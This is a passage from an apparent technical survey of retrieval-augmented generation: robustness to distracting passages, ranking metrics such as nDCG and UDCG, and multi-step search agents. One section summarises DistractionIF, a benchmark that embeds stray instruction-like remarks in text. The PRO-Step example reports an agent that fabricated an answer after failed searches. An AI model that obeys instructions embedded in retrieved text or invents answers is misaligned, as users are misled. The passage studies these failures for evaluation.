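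Comparing answers to the same question rules out harder questions as the explanation for longer answers. But it doesn't show that extra reasoning causes the errors, because a model may write more once it has already gone wrong. In a separate analysis, accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as the distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the extra reasoning was probably about text that looked relevant.

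Zhang and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation, but going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step lowered its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3%.

The two findings are compatible. Zhang and colleagues mostly compared no reasoning with some, and the meaningless text they added did not suggest a wrong answer. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 made almost none of the calculation errors that this text had caused without reasoning. Lee and colleagues compared shorter and longer reasoning about misleading text, where each further step can build on a false lead. No experiment here varies both the kind of distractor and the amount of reasoning, so this explanation is untested.

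Models trained to reason while searching can also be fragile. *TRIO* (2026) tested one of them, Search-R1, on two sets of multi-step questions, replacing some of its top five passages with passages from around rank 1,000. When the number replaced rose from one to three, exact match fell from 15.3% to 1.4% on MuSiQue, but only from 19.2% to 16.0% on Bamboogle. Replacing passages can also remove evidence, so the large drop on MuSiQue may reflect missing evidence as well as a failure to ignore noise. But under the same two conditions, a different method, DRAG, fell only from 11.3% to 10.7% on MuSiQue.

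### Are stronger models more robust?

Robustness depends on the kind of distracting text, even within the Qwen3 family. Lee and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found that larger ones generally lost less accuracy when given distracting text. The improvement was greatest between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the two largest models had almost the same results.

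Larger Qwen3 models did worse than smaller ones when given false passages, even when the prompt also contained the correct passage. When Wang and colleagues included both passages, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to the false answer on 14.7% of the questions whose answers it had known, the 14-billion model on 26.0% and the 32-billion model on 27.5%, averaged over both passage orders.

Larger Qwen3 models were also worse at ignoring instructions that did not come from the user. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark that gives a model one task, such as translating a text or extracting names from it. The text contains three stray remarks that look like instructions, such as "Output as JSON". A model passes only if it completes the task, ignores all three remarks and keeps the correct format.

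Without reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. Reasoning lowered the pass rates of the dense models, which had up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised those of three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Because the mixture-of-experts models included the largest ones, the study cannot separate the effect of their design from that of size.

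Su and colleagues suggest that larger models read more structure into a text and treat incidental remarks as commands. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Failed outputs had 2.24 times the perplexity of correct ones for the smallest model, but only 1.30 times for the 32-billion-parameter model. However, the failed outputs came from the largest Qwen3 model and the correct ones from Gemini 3 Pro. The ratio may have fallen because larger Qwen3 models assign higher probability to text in their own family's style.

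In the same study, leading proprietary models usually did better than the others, though none resisted every stray instruction, so this decline does not show that the strongest models are generally the least robust. The tasks involve transforming a text rather than answering a question from it, but a RAG system could have the same problem if it retrieves an email, a draft or meeting notes that contain instructions for someone else.

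Training can make a model both more accurate and less stable. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B answered 78.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.5% for the base model. Its worst-tail degradation was also higher, at 40.7% compared with 24.5%. As with the no-degradation rate, some of this increase may occur because a more accurate model has more correct answers to lose.

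### Similar documents or longer prompts?

A prompt with more distractors is usually longer, so length could cause some of the harm that researchers attribute to content. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects with 270 questions about 85 long documents. It gave each model the document with the answer, either alone or with two or four others. The other documents were similar in subject or chosen at random, and all had 10 to 40 pages. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

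| Other documents in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Two random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Two similar | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Four random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Four similar | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

Four similar documents lowered accuracy by 5.6 points for GPT-5 mini and 6.2 points for Grok 4.3, but by only 0.7 points (two questions) for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the combined results for two and four documents, similar documents lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy significantly more than random ones did. The other two models showed no clear difference between similar and random documents.

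Each score comes from a single run. The prompts with similar documents were about 11% longer with two documents and 6% longer with four, so length could explain part of the small difference for GPT-5 mini.

These losses are far smaller than the 51 points Gemini 2.5 Pro lost on MultihopRAG. One likely reason is that Luo and colleagues mostly chose documents for their similarity to the source document, not to the question. A document chosen this way may cover the same subject but contain nothing that resembles an answer, whereas a reranker selects passages that fit the question.

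### The newest results

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report on a new base model, describes a larger effect. When the developers added documents that did not contain the answer, scores on factual questions fell by 30–40% compared with the same test without documents. Training on such examples reduced the drop to 10%.

The test may exaggerate the problem. Before each question, the prompt showed four worked examples in which the documents supported the answer. These examples could have led the model to always take its answer from the documents, even when they did not contain the right one.

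The position of the evidence has little effect on some recent models. *RAG-Stress* (2026) tested models on TriviaQA questions under two instructions, with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. Under the stricter instruction, GPT-5.6 scored between 90.6 and 91.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 between 92.7 and 93.2, while Qwen3.8-Max varied more, from 84.5 to 90.1. Under the looser instruction, GPT-5.6 scored 95.7 with the evidence at the beginning and 91.8 with it at the end, so the effect of position can depend on the instruction.

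There is still little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Wang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-6 Astra to help word some of their passages, but the largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters.

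## How well ranking scores predict answer quality

Developers usually choose a ranker by its score on labelled test questions, because scoring a ranking takes much less work than generating and grading an answer for every setting. Recent work on RAG still does this. *CAR* (2026), for example, uses nDCG over the top five documents as its main ranking measure, though it also checks the answers.

Systems whose rankers have higher average ranking scores usually give better answers on average, but the scores on individual questions are much less useful for predicting which of a system's answers will be wrong.

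### Two assumptions behind nDCG

nDCG assumes that a reader's attention falls with rank and that irrelevant passages do no harm. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, tested both assumptions with language models as the readers.

In the first experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 500 questions as one relevant passage was moved down a list of irrelevant ones. nDCG fell with every step down, but accuracy was higher at both ends of the list than in the middle. With real search results, order usually has little effect on the answers, as explained earlier, so nDCG can fall sharply while the answers hardly change.

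The test of the second assumption used prompts with one relevant passage and either four weak distractors or four hard ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Generator | Four weak distractors | Four hard distractors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 82.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.3 | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.0 | 78.9 | 5.1 |
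| Mistral 7B | 88.3 | 82.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.8 | 78.7 | 9.1 |

If the relevant passage has the same rank in both prompts, nDCG, precision and recall are also the same. A developer who used any of these scores would see no reason to prefer the first prompt.

### How much relevance carries over to the answer

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, measured how closely the relevance of the passages matches the improvement in the answer. They used 97 questions for which human judges had graded many passages, and 6,980 search queries with about one labelled passage each. Llama 3 8B answered each question with and without the top passages. There were no reference answers, so the researchers scored an answer by its similarity to the closest passage labelled relevant. The utility of the passages is the relative change in that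 score:

utility = (score with passages − score without) / score without

Across the 97 questions, nDCG and utility had a small positive correlation. Some questions had highly relevant passages but little or no gain, while the researchers found no large gains from passages of low relevance. Relevant passages therefore seem necessary but not sufficient for a large gain.

The correlation also fell as the number of passages rose towards 15, although average utility tended to increase. Tian and colleagues suggest that longer lists include more irrelevant passages, which weaken the link between relevance and the answer.

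Comparing the rankers gives a clearer result. The table shows average utility on the 6,980 queries for BM25 and for MonoT5, a cross-encoder that reranked BM25's top 100 results.

| Ranker | 2 passages | 5 passages | 10 passages | 15 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
| MonoT5 | 0.092 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The better ranker led to better answers at every length, though its advantage shrank from 0.050 to 0.020. On the 97 questions, MonoT5 often did about as well as a selection of only relevant passages. Tian and colleagues conclude that more relevance adds little beyond some point. But with so few questions, their significance tests could easily miss a moderate difference.

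One of their results supports nDCG's discount for low ranks. Reversing the order of MonoT5's 15 passages lowered utility from 0.092 to 0.061, even though it put the top-ranked passage next to the question. Cuconasu and colleagues found that the same reversal usually helped slightly. It is unclear which result would hold elsewhere, because the two studies scored answers differently and an answer can be similar to a relevant passage without being correct.

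### Why questions and systems give different correlations

The same benefit from evidence can produce a weak correlation between ranking scores and answer quality across questions, but a perfect one across systems. In a hypothetical example, a generator answers 80% of questions correctly when the evidence is in the prompt and 40% when it is missing, and three rankers each supply the evidence for a different share of the questions.

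| Invented ranker | Questions with evidence | Accuracy | Correlation across its questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% | 0.41 |
| B | 80% | 72% | 0.36 |
| C | 90% | 76% | 0.28 |

Across the three rankers, accuracy rises linearly with the share of questions that have evidence, so the correlation is 1. Within any one ranker, the correlation across questions is weak, because the generator answers some questions correctly without the evidence and others incorrectly with it. Averaging over many questions evens out these exceptions.

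The values in the last column also fall as the rankers improve, even though evidence improves the answers by the same amount in every row. When nearly every question has its evidence, missing evidence can explain little of the variation in the answers. This could account for part of the decline that Tian and colleagues saw with longer lists.

The choice of ranker can change average answer quality a lot. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three rankers led to average F1 scores of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.48 on Natural Questions when the prompt included only the top two documents.

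But a ranker that is better on average still fails on some questions where the old one succeeded. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced BM25 with the embedding retriever BGE on 7,405 HotpotQA questions. The number of questions with at least one gold passage in the top ten rose from 6,484 to 7,088. This net gain of 604 consists of 747 questions gained and 143 lost.

Most of the 143 losses did not change the answer. Qwen 2.5 7B had answered only 24 of these questions correctly with BM25's passages, and it got all 24 wrong with BGE's. Nine answers also went from right to wrong in a control group of 143 questions for which both retrievers found a gold passage, so some of the 24 might have changed even without the loss.

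The share of questions lost also depends on the definition of success. When Irankhah and Arif required all of the gold passages, BGE lost 13.7% of the questions on which BM25 had succeeded, compared with 2.2% under the looser rule.

### Scoring a passage by the answer it produces

One way to bring ranking scores closer to answers is to replace relevance, as a person would judge it, with usefulness to the generator. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed a method called eRAG that gives the generator one passage at a time. If M(q, d) is the answer to question q from passage d alone, and y is the reference answer, the label for the passage is:

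label(d) = grade of M(q, d) against y

The grade can be exact match, F1 or any other answer score. The labels then replace relevance labels in nDCG, precision or another ranking measure. Testing 50 passages separately also takes less computation than processing them in one prompt, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

The table shows how well nDCG predicted answer quality with four kinds of label, for 50 passages from BM25. The figures are Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order.

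| Source of the labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Judgement by Mistral 7B | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Passage contains the reference answer | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| eRAG | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The human labels look worse here than they should because the annotators marked whole articles, and the researchers treated every passage in a marked article as relevant, even if it didn't contain the answer.

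The generator was T5-small, which has only 60 million parameters and encoded each passage separately before combining them. This is similar to how eRAG tests passages, so it should raise the correlation between eRAG's scores and answer quality. The correlation was slightly lower with a generator that read all the passages as one text. It also fell as the number of passages grew, since scoring each passage alone cannot capture how they work together.

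eRAG has another blind spot. A passage that leads the model to a wrong answer and one that makes it abstain both get a zero under exact match, although only the first is likely to do harm beside the right evidence.

### Subtracting the harm of distractors

Trappolini and colleagues therefore gave distractors negative scores in their own measure, Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG). The usefulness of passage p for question q is:

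u(q, p) = R × (1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p))

R is 1 for a relevant passage and −1 for an irrelevant one. For a relevant passage, u estimates how likely the model is to find the answer in it. For an irrelevant one, it is the distracting effect with a minus sign. UDCG averages the two kinds of score over all k passages in the prompt:

UDCG = σ(sum of positive u / k + γ × sum of negative u / k)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and γ sets the weight of the harm. In experiments, γ = 1/3 worked well for many models and datasets.

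Suppose the prompt contains one relevant passage with a usefulness of 0.9 and four distractors, either all hard (0.9) or all weak (0.1).

| Step | Four hard distractors | Four weak distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.9 / 5 = 0.18 | 0.9 / 5 = 0.18 |
| Harm | −3.6 / 5 = −0.72 | −0.4 / 5 = −0.08 |
| Benefit plus a third of the harm | −0.06 | 0.153 |
| UDCG | 0.485 | 0.538 |

Precision is 0.2 in both cases. With this γ, UDCG can only lie between about 0.42 and 0.73, so it is useful for comparing prompts, but a single score is not informative by itself. For example, a UDCG of 0.485 does not mean that 48.5% of answers will be correct.

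To test the measure, Trappolini and colleagues made ten prompts for each question, each with five passages drawn at random from the retriever's top 25. They ordered the ten by result, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers, and compared this order with the one each measure gave. Averaging their published correlations over six models and five datasets gives:

| Measure | Average correlation |
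|---|---|
| eRAG | 0.18 |
| nDCG | 0.54 |
| Precision | 0.58 |
| UDCG | 0.64 |

The paper reports that UDCG improves on nDCG by an average of 36%, but the published correlations give only about 18%. Plain precision also beat nDCG for every model on every dataset, simply by ignoring order. A version of UDCG with learned weights for each position did no better on average than the simple version.

UDCG's advantage over precision comes about equally from grading the relevant passages by usefulness and from subtracting the harm of distractors. On Natural Questions, precision averaged 0.55. Grading raised this to 0.58, and subtracting the harm of distractors raised it to 0.61.

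The test favours measures that start from relevance labels. Half of the prompts contained no relevant passage, and the researchers counted every answer to those prompts as wrong, even if the model answered correctly from its parametric knowledge. eRAG, by contrast, gives credit to a passage that leads to such an answer. The researchers also graded eRAG's answers by word overlap, which is a poor measure of correctness. eRAG's score of 0.18 therefore does not fairly contradict the results that Salemi and Zamani reported.

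These correlations compare different prompts for the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect them. They don't show that UDCG would pick the better of two rankers. UDCG also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and the tests covered only English questions with short, checkable answers.

### Covering every required fact

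UDCG is a poor fit for a question such as "What do companies X and Y pay their designers?" A passage that gives only one salary does not contain the full answer, so a judge might label it irrelevant. If the judge labels it relevant, two passages about company X count as much as one about each company.

Coverage measures start from a list of the facts, often called nuggets, that a good answer should contain. Subtopic recall is the share of those facts that appear anywhere in the top k. If a question needs one fact about each of two companies, X and Y, subtopic recall is 1/2 when both retrieved passages give only the fact about X, and 1 when one passage gives the fact about X and the other gives the fact about Y. Like nDCG, α-nDCG gives less credit to passages at lower ranks, and it also gives less credit to a fact that a higher passage already contains.

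Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, compared these measures with ordinary nDCG for long answers. They built 15 ranking systems by combining each of five retrievers with one of two rerankers or with none, and tested them on 19 requests for reports and 55 shorter questions. They measured the share of required facts that each answer included with a suitable citation. The table shows correlations with that share for a pipeline that searches once.

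| Measure of the ranking | Reports, by question | Reports, by system | Shorter questions, by question | Shorter questions, by system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-nDCG | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Subtopic recall | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| nDCG with relevance labels | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

Ordinary nDCG barely predicted which reports would be complete, but it ranked the systems about as well as the coverage measures did. With only 15 systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95 when the observed one is 0.85, so the differences in the "by system" columns are weak evidence that one measure is better than another. The evidence for coverage measures comes from the results for single questions, especially requests for reports.

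Ranking scores and answer scores agree partly because both are calculated from the same list of facts. For the shorter questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also labeled which documents contained which facts, and a Llama model of the same size wrote the answers.

The link between ranking scores and answer quality was much weaker for a pipeline that uses its first results to write new queries. On the reports, the correlation between α-nDCG and answer quality fell to 0.29 across systems. In a test with video, coverage in the ranking correlated negatively with coverage in the articles (−0.58). The model's training data probably already covered the events, and all ten systems scored between 86.6 and 90.9, which leaves little variation to explain.

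*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), which studied shorter answers, also supports measuring facts. It found a correlation near 0.7 between human ratings of answers and claim recall (the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages support). According to the study, the relevance of the passages alone probably could not explain such a high correlation.

Large evaluations have begun to build coverage into relevance grades. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that gives a passage 2 for covering one part of a complex request, 3 for two or three parts, and 4 for four or more. This rewards broad passages, but judges grade each passage separately, so two passages that cover the same parts both get full credit for them.

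### The case against penalising distractors

Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, agrees that order should not count but argues against penalizing distractors in the main score. Dallaire hypothesizes that strong generators with good prompts often resist distractors, so a fixed penalty could become outdated as models improve, but leaves testing this to future work. The results in the previous section support the hypothesis for some models and datasets and contradict it for others, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on MultihopRAG.

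Dallaire's alternative, RA-nWG@K, uses grades from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the passage clearly answers the question. Grade 5 always has a weight of 1, and grades 1 and 2 have a weight of 0. The weights in between depend on how many passages of each grade (n₃, n₄ and n₅) the search found for that question:

w₄ = 0.5 × n₅ / n₄, but at most 1

w₃ = 0.1 × n₅ / n₃, but at most 0.25

The score is the total weight of the K selected passages divided by the highest total that any K of the candidates could reach. Suppose a search finds two passages of grade 5, four of grade 4 and ten of grade 3. A grade 5 passage then has a weight of 1, while w₄ is 0.25 and w₃ is 0.02. The best three passages total 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25. A selection with one passage of each grade totals 1.27, so it scores 1.27 / 2.25 = 0.56.

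When grade-5 passages are rare, the lower grades get less weight, so many partly relevant passages cannot make up for a missing answer. Dividing by the best possible total makes scores comparable between questions with much evidence and questions with little. If the search finds no grade-5 passage, fixed weights apply, so a prompt that does not answer the question can still score high.

For easily distracted models, Dallaire suggests separately reporting the share of selected passages with grades 1 or 2. This would not reliably identify hard distractors, because the *One Piece* passage with the wrong date could well get a 3, the grade for related but insufficient information, and would then add to the score.

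There is also no direct evidence that RA-nWG@K predicts answer quality. In Dallaire's tests, adding a reranker raised RA-nWG@K from 0.566 to 0.804 and the recall of good passages from 0.592 to 0.835, but both metrics are calculated from the same grades.

### Which measure suits which task

| Task | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the search results | nDCG | Ignores the harm done by distractors |
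| The retriever selects candidates for a reranker | Recall over the whole list | Ignores what the reranker will drop |
| A short answer from one passage, with a model told to abstain | UDCG, or precision if token probabilities are unavailable | Counts repeated evidence twice |
| An answer that combines several facts | Subtopic recall | Needs a list of the required facts |
| A long report | α-nDCG or subtopic recall | Predicts little once the system writes its own further queries |
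| A collection where some questions have far more evidence than others | RA-nWG@K | Untested against answers |

Whichever measure developers choose, they should apply it to the text that reaches the generator. In *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026), recall in the top five explained only 8.5% of the variation in answer F1 on HotpotQA. Adding a variable for whether the final prompt contained the answer text raised this to 25.7%. When all the gold passages were in the top five, the system still dropped the answer for 27% of questions while fitting the passages into a limited prompt.

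Ranking measures are also a poor guide to how well several improvements will work together. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, found that three changes that should have raised nDCG by a combined 47% raised it by only 17%. The changes that most improved nDCG also differed from those that most improved faithfulness, the degree to which the retrieved passages support the answer. The nDCG and faithfulness scores came from different sets of questions (93 and 56), which may explain part of the mismatch. A perfectly faithful answer can also be wrong if the passage it relies on is false.

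When two rankers have similar scores, a developer can choose between them by generating answers with both on the same few hundred questions and counting how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

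## When an agent searches repeatedly

In most of the experiments so far, the system searched once and then answered. An agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. On hard questions it may search more than 20 times, each time with a new ranking and a new cut-off. If one search drops a passage, a later search can still find it. But the agent bases each new query on its earlier conclusions, so an early mistake can misdirect every later search.

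### One ranking error, two outcomes

In an invented example, an agent is asked which university the director of the 1998 film *The Salt Road* attended. Anna Berg directed that film, and David Cole directed a remake in 2015. In the first search, the ranker puts the passage about the original below the cut-off, so the agent receives only passages about the remake.

| Step | Agent that recovers | Agent that compounds the error |
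|---|---|---|
| After search 1 | Sees that the passages are about a 2015 film | Concludes that Cole is the director |
| Search 2 | "The Salt Road 1998 director" finds Berg | "David Cole university" finds Leeds |
| Search 3 | "Anna Berg university" finds Oslo | None |
| Answer | Oslo (correct) | Leeds (wrong) |

The ranker makes the same single mistake in both runs. In the second run, its next ranking is perfect for the query it receives, so a developer who scored each search separately would not see why the answer was wrong.

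Suppose each search finds the evidence for its step with probability p. After a miss, the agent detects the problem and searches again with probability r. Otherwise it accepts a wrong conclusion and the answer fails. The chance of completing one step is then:

p + (1 − p)·r·p + (1 − p)²·r²·p + … = p / (1 − r(1 − p))

The table shows the percentage chance of completing every step with a weaker ranker (p = 0.70) and a better one (p = 0.85).

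| Steps in the question | No recovery, weaker ranker | No recovery, better ranker | r = 0.8, weaker ranker | r = 0.8, better ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 85.0 | 92.1 | 96.6 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 72.3 | 84.8 | 93.3 |
| 6 | 11.8 | 37.7 | 61.1 | 81.2 |

For a one-step question, recovery reduces the benefit of the better ranker from 15 points to 4.5. With six steps, the better ranker still adds 20 points, because the remaining risk applies at every step. The model overestimates recovery because it has no limit on searches and gives each one the same chance of success as the first, whereas a slightly reworded query will often miss the same passage again.

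Some designs limit an agent's ability to recover from errors. *GRASP* (2026) describes a system that splits a question into sub-questions and answers them in order. It can repeat a search within a step, but it cannot revise an answer after moving to the next step, so a wrong answer carries over into every later step.

### Comparing retrievers on a fixed collection

Researchers who test agents on the live web cannot easily tell how much the search engine contributes, because its methods are secret and its results change. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents and 830 questions. The questions come from BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find but easy to check. Student annotators spent over 400 hours verifying the evidence. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the final answer,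 and about 76 related documents that don't help answer it.

The agents received the first 512 tokens of the top five documents from each search. The table shows the effect of replacing BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong embedding retriever.

| Agent | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Searches, BM25 | Searches, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
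| gpt-oss-120b | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |

Every agent in the table gained at least 14 points while searching slightly less. GPT-4.1 reached 93.5% when it received all the evidence documents directly, so most of its errors came from failing to find the evidence.

An agent that searches repeatedly can also find much of the evidence that a single query misses. When the researchers used the whole question as a single query, BM25's top 100 results included only 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 found 61.7% of them with BM25, although its 23 searches returned at most about 116 documents. With the Qwen3 retriever, the single query found 47.7% and GPT-5 found 79.0%. The agents saw about as many documents as the single query returned, so their new queries must account for most of the difference.

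Part of the gap between the two retrievers, though, comes from BM25's default settings. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that these settings penalise long documents too little for this collection, whose documents average more than 5,000 words. With the smaller agent gpt-oss-20b, BM25 scored 25.9% on the default settings and 44.3% on settings that had worked well for another document collection. The Qwen3 retriever scored 42.1%. Better retrieval helps these agents, but the original comparison does not show that embedding-based retrieval is better than keyword search.

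### What a reranker adds

Meng and colleagues then split the documents into 2.8 million passages and tested rerankers. The table shows how gpt-oss-20b performed when monoT5, a cross-encoder, reranked BM25's results before the agent received the top five.

| Passages reranked per search | Evidence recall | Accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.616 | 0.572 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 0.660 | 0.631 | 29.9 |
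| 20 | 0.701 | 0.674 | 29.0 |
| 50 | 0.716 | 0.689 | 27.6 |

Reranking 50 passages raised accuracy by 11.7 points, a relative gain of about 20%. This brought a small open model with a keyword retriever close to the 70.1% that GPT-5 reached with the Qwen3 retriever on whole documents. Half of the gain came from reranking the first ten passages, and going from 20 to 50 added only 1.5 points. Accuracy was still rising at 50, which is consistent with the harm Jacob and colleagues found from reranking very long lists, because their lists were up to a hundred times longer.

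Reranking did not make up for a weaker retriever. On the same passages, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.417 with the Qwen3 retriever and at most 0.568 after reranking, still slightly below its score with BM25 and no reranker. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) found that the best ranker varied with the collection and with how agents opened documents.

### Queries that rankers misread

BM25 did well on passages partly because of how agents write queries. One of gpt-oss-20b's searches was `"90+7" attendance 61700`, a string of keywords with an exact phrase in quotation marks. Many embedding retrievers and rerankers were trained on natural-language questions, so such queries differ from their training data.

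Rank1, a reranker that reasons before it scores a passage, made a typical mistake with the query `"section 4.1" radiation protein 2010`. The agent was searching for a document that contained these separate terms. Rank1 treated "radiation protein" as a single concept and scored an irrelevant medical passage 0.999. Overall, reasoning gave Rank1 no clear advantage over simpler rerankers.

Meng and colleagues tried having a language model translate each query into a question. Given only the query `"61,880" football attendance`, the model wrote "What is the football attendance number 61,880?", which doesn't reflect what the agent was looking for. When it also received the agent's latest reasoning, it wrote "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?" Questions written with the reasoning raised accuracy from 0.417 to 0.459 with the Qwen3 retriever, and from 0.580 to 0.613 when only Rank1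 received them. Questions written from the query alone helped little or not at all. BM25 did slightly worse with the questions that used the reasoning, probably because it benefits from exact keywords.

Rewriting queries can also do harm. *QREF* (2026) placed a separate model between an agent and a web search engine to refine the agent's queries. A trained model raised the agent's accuracy on BrowseComp from 39.9% to 44.4% and cut its average number of turns from 46 to 30. An untrained model lowered accuracy from the same baseline to 30.7% and increased the average to 58 turns.

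*AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) skips the translation and gives the agent's reasoning directly to the retriever. One agent searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and an ordinary retriever returned pages about video game studios. In its reasoning, the agent had explained that it was looking for a musician who had made a track, probably progressive house, in a studio's back room. The researchers trained a retriever on 5,238 examples of reasoning, query and documents. The table shows how the training and the reasoning each affected accuracy, in per cent, on BrowseComp-Plus.

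| Retriever | Tongyi-DeepResearch | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, query only | 48.7 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| Untrained, query and reasoning | 55.5 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained, query only | 59.4 | 59.2 | 57.5 |
| Trained, query and reasoning | 66.3 | 67.0 | 64.7 |
| Untrained, query only, plus a reranker | 55.7 | 53.5 | 55.5 |

For Tongyi-DeepResearch, the two changes together added 17.6 points and reduced the number of searches from 31 to 26. Reasoning added 7 to 8 points for every agent with the trained retriever, but almost nothing for GLM-4.7 with the untrained one. The trained retriever also did better than the reranker, which scored the top 20 results without access to the reasoning.

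### Evidence that errors compound

In individual runs, one wrong conclusion can lead to others. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web searches about Korean subjects, describes a pattern it calls "candidate capture", in which the agent settles on a candidate answer early, searches only for pages about it, and assumes it meets any conditions not yet checked. In one run, the agent returned a song from the soundtrack of the wrong television drama.

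In a case from *PRO-Step* (2026), an agent searched for the broadcaster NBC when it needed CBS. It repeated the same useless search four times and then made up an answer. When a second model checked each step, the agent changed direction and completed the chain. These cases show that errors can compound, but not how often they do.

In one experiment, AgentIR trained another retriever to use the agent's recent history, including old queries, reasoning and retrieved documents. With Tongyi-DeepResearch, this scored 60.0%, barely more than the 59.4% for the query alone and well below the 66.3% for the latest reasoning. In 11.45% of the runs, the agent found no evidence documents. Those runs averaged 37 search turns, compared with 27 for all runs.

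The researchers suggest that irrelevant documents from one search became part of the next query and led to more irrelevant documents. Old guesses cause a similar problem. While looking for the musician, the agent had considered Finland and the composer Jesper Kyd before it settled on Otto Knows from Sweden. The failed guesses no longer appeared in its latest reasoning, but they remained in the full history. The long runs are weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy, because a very hard question could cause both a long search and a failure to find anything.

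Lee and colleagues used NoisyBench, their test with distracting text, to compare plain models with agents, which were reasoning models given tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on clean problems but worse with every kind of added text. They explain that agents trust tool results too much, carry half-formed ideas from noisy text into later steps, and call more tools in response.

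The reversal is consistent with compounding, but the experiment does not isolate that effect, because the distracting text came with the problem rather than from a bad ranking in one of the agent's own searches. Most of the NoisyBench datasets also don't test RAG, so an agent may fail on them for other reasons.

If ranking errors compound strongly, rankings might get worse as a run goes on. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 research questions, an agent that used Google Search, and several rerankers. A language model graded each selection of documents against criteria written for the question, such as whether the documents together covered the answer. Every reranker's scores fell with each round.

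Jiang and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in what the agent searches for, not to worse reranking. Early searches gather broad information, while later ones look for specific missing facts and return a narrower set of candidates. The grading probably contributes to the fall, because it applies the criteria for the whole question to every round. A search can therefore score low even if it finds exactly the fact the agent was missing. The falling scores are not good evidence of compounding, although they don't rule it out.

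### Results with newer agents

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, gave six agents the same retriever and the same BrowseComp-Plus questions. In the table, recall measures how many of the documents containing the final answer an agent found, as a share averaged over the questions.

| Agent | Accuracy | Recall | Median searches |
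|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
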